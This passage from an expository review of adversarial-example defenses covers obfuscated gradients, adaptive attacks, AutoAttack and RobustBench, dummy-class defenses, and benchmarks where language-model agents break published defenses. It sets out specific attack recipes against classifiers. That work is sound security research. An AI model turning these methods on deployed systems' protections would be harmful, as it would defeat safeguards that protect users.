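| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.031 | No adaptive attack succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.031 | Single-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, max-norm 0.031 | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.031 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
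| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, L2 0.005 | Under 5% of unlimited attacks succeeded on the strongest model | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, max-norm 0.031 | 45.8% accuracy | 47% |

The first version of the paper covered only these eight defenses and reported that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The ninth, added later, was a variant of adversarial training and did not rely on them.

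Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbours are spaced, as a way to study adversarial examples. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, but they had argued that a detector based on it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues fooled the detector without taking it into account, by making adversarial examples that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

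### Warning signs in the developers' own figures

Readers could have doubted several of these defenses without building an attack, because the original papers contained two of the warning signs of a weak attack. For example, under thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67%.

The warning sign for Defense-GAN was that an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image still failed on most images. The same sign appeared in the tests of local intrinsic dimensionality, where the developers' adaptive attack never succeeded.

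Two other signs are a single-step attack outperforming a multi-step attack and random sampling outperforming a gradient-based attack. Readers can see these signs only if the developers ran both attacks in each comparison and published the results. Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning only with single-step attacks, so there were no multi-step results for comparison.

### Thirteen more defenses

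*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. All the developers in the 2020 sample had also published their code or supplied it on request, whereas in 2018 the code was complete for only four defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from recent meetings of three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They wanted each defense to illustrate a different idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they picked, whatever the outcome. For each one, they read the paper, wrote down guesses about the defense's weak points, studied the code, and then built and revised attacks, recording the failed attempts too.

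They circumvented all thirteen defenses. They informed the developers of each defense beforehand and offered them the adversarial examples. Twelve groups replied and confirmed the results. The following table gives the results for six defenses on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 in the max-norm, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under new attack | Why the earlier attack fell short |
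|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients held only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Repeated logarithms made the gradients unstable |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | The search stopped after ten steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | It averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | It did not average gradients over the randomness |
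| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | It raised the scores of irrelevant detectors |

None of the new attacks required a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the failures to method, since the developers had the tools but often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Some mistakes were mundane. For the diverse ensemble, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps brought it to 10%. In another case, the developers wrote their own version of PGD and left out the sign operation. Without it, the steps shrink with the gradient, which can be as small as 10⁻⁵ when the classifier is confident, so the attack barely changed the input.

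k-Winners-Take-All was unusual because its developers broke the gradient on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

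Combining k-Winners-Take-All or ME-Net with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, as was also true of thermometer encoding. With adversarial training but without ME-Net, the same architecture reaches over 40% accuracy under attack.

### One defense in detail

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, to withstand attack because it looked sound. One version uses an ordinary classifier and ten detectors, one for each class. The classifier labels the image, the detector for that label scores it, and the system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. The developers train each detector on adversarial examples from the other classes, so the "deer" detector, for instance, should give a low score to an altered image of a horse.

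The developers had written an adaptive attack with two stages. While the classifier still gives the right label, the attack pushes it towards a wrong one. Once the label is wrong, the attack raises the highest score among all detectors except the one for the true class:

max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x + δ),

where hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i and y is the true label.

This formula rewards raising the highest detector score, even when that detector doesn't affect whether the system accepts the image. Suppose the picture shows a horse and the classifier now labels it "deer". The system checks only the deer detector, but if the truck detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising that one. The formula's value improves and the attacker uses up a limited budget, while the system keeps rejecting the image.

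Tramèr and colleagues fixed the target in advance:

1. Choose a wrong class, say "deer".
2. Change the image until the classifier prefers "deer" by a small margin.
3. Spend the remaining effort on raising the score of the deer detector, returning to step 2 if the margin is lost.
4. Do this for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps of PGD each, and keep the best result.

With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on a second version of the defense, in which the detectors also choose the label, reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, again below that of plain adversarial training.

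Tramèr and colleagues stopped after doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defense is also simple and showed no sign of hidden gradients, so they considered it unlikely that a better attack would lower accuracy much further. This is a judgement by experienced attackers, and the defense's original developers had made a similar one using much the same checks.

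### Limits of expert re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses in the 2020 study from a much larger number because they found them interesting, so the result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. They picked one defense because it strengthened an earlier one and so seemed a strong candidate, and another because few defenses existed for its threat model. The 2018 figure of seven in nine is easier to interpret because it covers every eligible paper at one conference, but the sample is small and comes from a single year.

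The accuracies that remain after these attacks are also a poor way to rank the defenses, because the attackers did not put equal effort into each one. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking Mixup inference at 43.9% accuracy because further attempts would have taken too much computation. That was close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense. They left one adversarially trained variant of ME-Net untested because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time.

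A defense may seem to work only because nobody has found the right attack yet. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner thought randomization was promising, but within a year, attacks that averaged gradients had reduced two randomized defenses to 0% accuracy.

A broken defense may still contain a useful idea. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. When Tramèr and colleagues removed this step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although its developers had not used adversarial training. Training on reconstructed pictures had apparently made the classifier slightly robust.

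It is also hard to separate the effect of the measure from the skill of the people who used it. The developers had also reported attack success rates, but these were misleadingly low. Specialists refuted the developers' claims by computing the same measure with better attacks. Tramèr and colleagues believe that this work has to be done by hand for each defense, although automated attacks such as AutoAttack had begun to break some of the same defenses. Carlini writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that the four of them took two months to break the thirteen defenses.

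### Why flawed evaluations pass review

Carlini had expected to find that defenses had clearly improved since 2018. His biggest worry was that they still failed in the same way, by making gradient descent difficult. Many developers knew about this problem and argued at length that their defenses did not have it.

He gives three reasons why such papers keep appearing at leading conferences. The first is that testing a defense properly is hard, especially for machine learning researchers with no background in security. They are used to measuring accuracy on a fixed test set, where nobody is trying to make the model fail.

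There are also too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers at a time, so some will go to reviewers who have never attacked a defense, and checking someone else's evaluation is even harder than doing one. A few flawed papers are then accepted by chance.

Finally, developers have little to gain from testing their own defenses thoroughly. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly. But strong attacks take time to develop, and few people will put in that time when reviewers don't ask for such attacks and a successful one would make the paper much harder to publish.

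In Carlini's experience, reviewers tend to reject a defense unless the paper claims high accuracy under every threat model, and papers that claim this are nearly always wrong. He would prefer conferences to accept more defenses with modest results under a narrow but realistic threat model.

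## Standardized tests and automated attackers

Flawed evaluations would do less damage if reviewers and readers could test a defense by running a program. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced such a program, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could get their evaluations wrong. They thought the field lacked a reliable test that didn't have to be adjusted for each new defense.

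AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model, dataset and norm. The user supplies the model, the images and the perturbation budget, and the program returns the model's accuracy under attack.

### How AutoAttack works

Anyone who runs ordinary PGD has to choose a step size and a loss function, and a bad choice of either can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack uses a variant called Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the search. It begins with steps of twice the budget, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

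- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long stretch before the first checkpoint lets the attack explore, and the smaller steps later refine the best result. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

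Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual loss function, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. It did worse mostly on models with obfuscated gradients, where very large steps worked best.

The usual loss function, cross-entropy, causes a different problem. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities, and cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the true label. Suppose a model with three classes gives a picture of a horse the scores 10 for "horse", 8 for "deer" and 5 for "truck". Then p is about 88%. If the developers multiply all scores by 100, the model still gives every image the same label, but p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the same changes to the image would still fool the model.

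Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₁ − z₃).

z_y is the score of the true label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive once the model predicts the wrong label.

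The four attacks run in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so a defense cannot stop it by hiding them.

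Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. This saves time and automatically gives the worst result for each image, as Carlini and colleagues had recommended. In a tutorial provided with the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues run two of the attacks in sequence on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model initially classifies 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fools it on 19 of these, and APGD with DLR then fools it on one of the remaining 27. After 17 seconds, the model still classifies 26 images (52%) correctly, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

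### The 2020 test of published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 defense papers, most from leading conferences. All but one model had lower accuracy under attack than its original paper reported. Among the 49 models that did not use randomness, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 and more than 30 points lower for eight. For randomized defenses, they averaged 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine of these tests, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

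The one exception differed from its published figure by only 0.03 points. Its developers had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Developers could therefore get an accurate figure with existing tools if they searched thoroughly enough.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the defenses. The two highest robust accuracies claimed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.45% and 26.93%, below the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues. None of the ten models that scored highest under AutoAttack lost as much as five points from its published accuracy.

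The following table lists five CIFAR-10 models by developer and shows their accuracy under each attack. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

| Developers | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
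| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Any of the four attacks can fail badly when used alone. The model by Pang and colleagues seems highly robust to APGD with cross-entropy but has no robustness to APGD with DLR. FAB found no adversarial examples for the model by Xiao and colleagues, while Square Attack did better on it than all the gradient-based attacks. APGD with DLR was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. The largest gap for APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points.

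Croce and Hein's sample leaves out several defenses whose developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, and these may have been better or worse than the rest. Some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little, but neither problem could explain a drop of 30 points.

The results suggest that refuting many of these claims required no special insight into the defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed two months to design attacks on thirteen defenses by hand. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy figures for several times as many models without being adapted to each defense, although experts had to build it first. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

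### RobustBench and RobustML

AutoAttack also needs agreed conditions, or developers could report results at whatever budget suits them. RobustBench sets these conditions for its leaderboards. The max-norm budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget is 0.5. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' results. Developers must have a public paper and share the model's weights with the RobustBench team. The team may temporarily list a model as unverified if its weights haven't been shared yet.

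With the developers' permission, the team also publishes the weights in a common format, so anyone can load a model with two lines of code. This removes much of the work that slowed earlier critics such as Athalye and colleagues, who had to rebuild several defenses before attacking them. The collection had more than 80 models by 2021. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 defended models across the four leaderboards for adversarial examples.

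RobustML, an earlier website, had a similar aim but no standard attack. It listed developers' claims next to any attacks that other researchers submitted. According to Croce and colleagues, submissions were too rare for the site to give a full picture of the field. Claims that nobody had attacked stayed on the list. On RobustBench, every defense gets at least one serious attack, even if no other researcher chooses to test it.

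RobustBench still invites outside attacks. Next to each model's AutoAttack result, it lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. This second figure usually adds little. *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, preserves a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with entries up to 2024. Only 14 of its 94 defended models had a figure below the AutoAttack result, and only two of these differed by more than half a percentage point. Twelve of the 14 lower figures came from the model developers' own papers, and the RobustBench team produced one of the other two.

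This may be because AutoAttack's estimates are close to the true values for most of these models, or because few people have tried to improve on them. Developers who ran an additional strong attack gained very little, often 0.01 to 0.06 points, which favours the first explanation. But their attack also followed gradients, so it might have missed the same adversarial examples. Either way, volunteers have contributed little to RobustBench, as was the case with RobustML, and RobustBench has worked better mainly because it doesn't depend on them.

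### Defenses the leaderboard excludes

RobustBench does not accept every kind of defense. Croce and colleagues exclude models with any of the following properties:

- **Zero gradients.** With defenses such as thermometer encoding, APGD and FAB have nothing to follow, and an attacker has to design a smooth stand-in for each one.
- **Randomness.** Averaging gradients often works, but not always.
- **An optimization loop at inference.** Computing gradients through a search like the one in Defense-GAN is very difficult or expensive.

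Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defenses with these properties usually make attacks harder but add little robustness. They would rather have reliable figures for some defenses than unreliable figures for all. They acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will drop an exclusion if someone develops a reliable standard test for that type of defense.

RobustBench's rules would exclude at least five of the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues circumvented in 2018, as well as randomized smoothing, which has a valid proof. Its figures are more trustworthy because the rules exclude many of the cases in which accuracy under a standard attack is most misleading. But the developers of an excluded defense can still publish a high figure elsewhere, and someone then has to attack the defense by hand.

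Croce and colleagues mention DEEPSEC, an earlier platform that tested many combinations of attacks and defenses. Carlini had criticised it for averaging the results of several attacks, because adding a useless attack then makes a defense look better. If one attack leaves 0% accuracy and another leaves 80%, the average is 40%, but robust accuracy is 0%.

### k-Winners-Take-All and the warning flag

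AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. Xiao and colleagues developed k-Winners-Take-All, the defense that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and makes the loss change abruptly. They claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 model. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, which refuted the claim but was still far too high.

Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This was a known warning sign, and the gradients were evidently misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

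Relative to the model's clean accuracy of 79.28%, the attack success rate rose from 33.9% in the original paper to 76.7% with AutoAttack and 90.7% with the extra restarts. The remaining robust accuracy of 7.40% may still be an overestimate, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a different model with the same defense to 0.16%.

After this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard then marks the result as potentially unreliable, so critics know where an adaptive attack is most likely to succeed.

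The copy on Nicholas Carlini's website shows one other CIFAR-10 model with this mark. Its developers added a component based on differential equations to an existing defended model whose best known accuracy was 66.56%. AutoAttack measured the new model's accuracy at 71.28%, an apparent gain of almost five points. But adding adversarial examples made on the original model to the AutoAttack results lowered the new model's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's. This attack did not require gradients from the new component.

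### The current leaders

Because of such corrections, the leading CIFAR-10 model depends on which figure one uses. By AutoAttack alone, the leader is the model with 75.28% in Bunzel's count, built with MeanSparse, a method for modifying a model after training. The tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench software appear to use the strongest known attack for each model. In those tables, the MeanSparse model has 73.10%, just behind the 73.71% of a model published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. The Bartoldson model has the better claim to first place because these lower figures are closer to true robust accuracy.

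In the same tables, MIMIR ranks first for ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, with 59.68%. Its paper first appeared in December 2023. A MeanSparse model has 58.92%, the figure that *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* gave for the best ImageNet model. Bunzel's higher figure of 62.12% is probably another AutoAttack result that a different attack has since lowered.

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose steadily but slowly, from 65.87% in late 2020 to 71.07% in the 2024 copy. Bunzel counted 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026, all from 2024 or earlier. Researchers may have stopped improving on the best models or stopped submitting new ones.

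Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), published in November, used it on networks trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and reported 50.45% on CIFAR-10. On these networks, FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed. This is common for adversarially trained models, whose gradients are usually informative, and it is one reason AutoAttack has remained a good test for them.

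### Dummy classes

A fixed test encourages defenses that do well on that test in particular. Croce and colleagues asked for outside attacks partly because they were aware of this danger. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a type of defense whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimates, although the defense appears to meet all three of RobustBench's conditions.

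The defense Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 pairs every class with a dummy class. A ten-class model then has twenty outputs, including both "horse" and "dummy horse". Developers train the model to label ordinary pictures of horses "horse" and adversarial ones "dummy horse". In use, the model reports either output as "horse", so an attacker has to make some other class score higher than both.

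AutoAttack searches for something easier than a wrong answer, because its loss functions reward raising any other output above "horse", including "dummy horse". If the original scores are 5 for "horse", 4 for "dummy horse" and 3 for "deer", the attack may change them to 3, 6 and 4. "Horse" no longer has the highest score, so the attack has met its goal, but the model still answers "horse". The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training had a similar flaw, because its attack raised the scores of detectors that had no influence on the outcome.

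Yu and colleagues changed the goal of the search. If class y has the dummy partner y + K, where K is the number of real classes, a successful attack needs

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < max over all other outputs of z_i.

Their attack, DAWA, uses a loss with two parts, one that pushes down the true class and one that pushes down its dummy partner. The weight on the true class is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K}))),

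and the dummy partner gets 1 − α. The constant c controls how sharply the weight shifts from one to the other. With scores of 3 for "horse" and 6 for "dummy horse", and c = 1, α is about 0.05. The attack then puts 95% of the weight on lowering "dummy horse", the output that currently protects the model. If "horse" rises to the top again, the weight shifts back.

The table gives their results at 8/255 for models that combine dummy classes with three types of adversarial training.

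| Dataset | Type of adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard (PGD) | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard (PGD) | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

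More computation would not have solved the problem. AutoAttack uses 4,900 steps, by Yu and colleagues' count. DAWA lowered the first model's accuracy below AutoAttack's final result in three steps, and to 32.01% in 100. On CIFAR-10, DAWA left all three models less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network was under AutoAttack (44.04%).

Yu and colleagues write that the defense exploits known weaknesses in standard tests. Its developers may not have meant to deceive anyone. They presented dummy classes as a way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training, and most researchers expected them to test with AutoAttack. A high AutoAttack score was good evidence of robustness for earlier models because their developers had not changed what counts as a wrong answer, as dummy classes do.

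The automatic warning offers little protection here because it compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks. This comparison can expose misleading gradients, but not a goal that is wrong for all the attacks. Yu and colleagues had to read how the defense worked and work out what an attacker should aim for. They could then show the error with the same measure under which it had gone unnoticed.

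Cases like this also make it difficult to evaluate attacks. Before RobustBench, researchers commonly tested new attacks on just two well-known defended models per dataset. Croce and colleagues note that on one of these, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. Differences this small hardly show which attack is better in general, and an attack's developers may have tuned it to these two models. The larger RobustBench collection helps with both problems. But it excludes some defenses, and most of its best models rely on adversarial training, so an attack that does well on all of them may still fail against a defense based on a new idea.

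### AI agents that write attacks

No fixed program can anticipate every defense, so some researchers have tried to automate the expert's work with AI agents, which are language models that can run code, look at the results and try again. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can break published defenses on their own.

An agent can receive the paper, the developers' code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget, and it may use any method and any amount of computation. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

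The team describes the task as "mechanistically verifiable". A program scores an agent by checking the size of each change, running the model on the returned images and counting the correct answers, so nobody has to judge whether the attack was sensible or even understand it. The score is also the result that human attackers would publish. By contrast, there is no simple way to measure how good a software engineer an agent is, so benchmarks use a related measure, such as how many small programming problems it can solve.

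#### From 612,495 papers to 46

The most laborious part was finding defenses that still ran. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe the selection:

1. They collected almost all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, 612,495 in total.
2. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning.
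3. A language model picked out 1,652 that might propose defenses.
4. After removing papers without a link to code, the team read the rest and kept 211 definite defenses that differed enough from one another. They left out most variants of adversarial training, because the same attack would work on all of them.
5. They tried to run the code, and succeeded for 46 papers.

Some papers had more than one defense or implementation, which brought the total to 51. The team added 24 exercises from a self-study course, for which Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to analyse.

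About four out of five of the 211 defenses had public code that still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The team stresses that this doesn't mean the papers were wrong, but it weakens the idea that open code makes claims easy to check. Only a few years after a defense is released, checking it may require repairing or rebuilding it.

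#### Results and common failures

The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise versions but only 37% of the real defenses, or about 19 of 51. Success on one set was a poor guide to success on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 broke almost equal shares of the exercises, 75% and 79% respectively, but 13% and 30% of the real defenses.

The March version shows where agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues had found that general-purpose coding agents could not break any of the defenses. They therefore built an agent that worked through four stages, and gave this breakdown for the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the 51 real defenses:

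| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful multi-step attack | 11 |

Twenty of the 51 attempts failed at the first stage. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. These failures were due more to the old code than to the strength of the defenses.

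Other failures came from defenses that contained a step with no useful gradient, which had also misled many human developers. The agent often failed to find a good substitute. In one case, it wrote its own gradient for the step, which returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but following that gradient did not lead to adversarial examples. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

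Prior knowledge of a published attack seems to have made little difference. Some of the defenses already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but success rates did not rise much even when the team gave the agents the paper that described the attack. In early experiments, giving them the paper that proposed the defense did not help either, because they got stuck on the code before they could use the paper.

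An attack that succeeds on the benchmark doesn't always break the original defense, because the team may have used poor settings or simplified some defenses to get them running. The team warns against treating the results as final. To refute a particular paper, a critic would still have to confirm that the code matched the developers' model.

#### What cheaper attackers could change

In the March version, an attempt by a single-model agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. A flawed defense may therefore not be tested until a human expert has collected enough others like it, whereas a reviewer with a capable agent could test it before publication.

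The published results are probably out of date. The newest model in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest in the final paper is Claude Opus 4. There seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026. Current agents are much better at working with unfamiliar code, which was the most common obstacle in 2025, so they would probably break well over 37% of the real defenses.

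Agents have also begun to devise new attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that their algorithms for attacking language models outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for new defenses.

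## Dated cases: how long corrections took

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) reports that a specialist typically needs only a few hours to break a published defense. Claims that these defenses worked usually stood for months, so for most of that time probably nobody was attacking them.

The table gives two lags, one from the first public version, which may be a preprint or a conference submission posted online, and one from the opening of the conference. Conferences seldom publish acceptance dates for individual papers, so the opening date stands in for acceptance, which usually comes a few months earlier. A negative lag means the break appeared before the conference.

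| Defense | First public version | Conference | First public break | Lag from first version | Lag from conference | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven defenses, ICLR 2018 | 27 Oct 2017 | 30 Apr 2018 | 1 Feb 2018 | 97 days | −88 days | One group said it had not intended a defense |
| Guided denoiser, CVPR 2018 | Dec 2017 | Jun 2018 | Feb 2018 | 2 months | −4 months | Discussed the defense with later attackers |
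| Pixel Deflection, CVPR 2018 | Jan 2018 | Jun 2018 | 10 Apr 2018 | Over 2 months | −2 months | Discussed the defense with the attackers |
| Diverse ensemble, ICML 2019 | Jan 2019 | Jun 2019 | 19 Feb 2020 | 13 months | 8 months | 12 of 13 groups in the study confirmed |
| ME-Net, ICML 2019 | May 2019 | Jun 2019 | 19 Feb 2020 | 9 months | 8 months | As above |
| k-Winners-Take-All, ICLR 2020 | May 2019 | Apr 2020 | 19 Feb 2020 | 9 months | −2 months | As above |
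| Error-correcting codes, NeurIPS 2019 | Dec 2019 | 8 Dec 2019 | 19 Feb 2020 | 73 days | 73 days | As above |
| AI-Guardian, S&P 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 | 20 Jul 2023 | 2 months | 2 months | Acknowledged the break |
| Sabre, S&P 2024 | By Mar 2024 | 20 May 2024 | 6 May 2024 | At least 6 weeks | −14 days | Acknowledged the first break, then changed the code |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, NeurIPS 2024 workshop | 8 Aug 2024 | Dec 2024 | After 10 Dec 2024 | Over 4 months | Unclear | Found an error in the first attack |

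The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. ICLR announced its 2018 decisions on 29 January, so the attack paper came three days after acceptance but more than three months after the defenses became public. Carlini has written that ME-Net came out in December 2019 and was broken two months later. Its preprint dates from May 2019, and counting from then, the lag is about nine months.

The four defenses from the 2020 study have different lags only because they came out at different times. Tramèr and colleagues published all their attacks on the same day, after two months of work, so at least eleven months of the diverse ensemble's thirteen-month lag passed before they started.

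### Two defenses at CVPR 2018

In 2018, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, accepted two defenses presented as robust to white-box attacks. Pixel Deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The guided denoiser uses a trained network to clean up the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced both defenses, Pixel Deflection and the denoiser, to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. They used a max-norm budget of 4/255, smaller than in the original papers. For Pixel Deflection, they needed the differentiable stand-in from the ICLR study. Against the denoiser, standard PGD run through the whole system produced the chosen wrong label every time.

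The denoiser's developers claimed "white-box" robustness only against an attacker who knew the classifier but was unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini's attack therefore did not strictly refute their claim. The pair replied that Carlini and Wagner had defined this "oblivious" attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against a very weak opponent. Many earlier defenses had already passed that test, and a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present.

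In February, Uesato and colleagues had already found the denoiser ineffective. The April note repeated the result with an attack anyone could run, because both groups of developers had released their code and trained models.

### AI-Guardian

In 2023 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top security conference, accepted a defense that depended on a secret. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) reported in *AI-Guardian* that the defense cut attack success from 97.3% to 3.2% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.9%.

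The developers choose a secret pattern that covers some pixels and a secret shuffle of the labels. They train one network to label ordinary images correctly and covered images with the shuffled label. For example, an ordinary image of a horse gets the label "horse", and a covered image of a horse gets "truck". To classify an image, the server covers it, runs the network and reverses the shuffle. An attacker may have the network's weights and may query the server, but isn't supposed to know the pattern or the shuffle.

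Carlini recovered the secrets in three steps:

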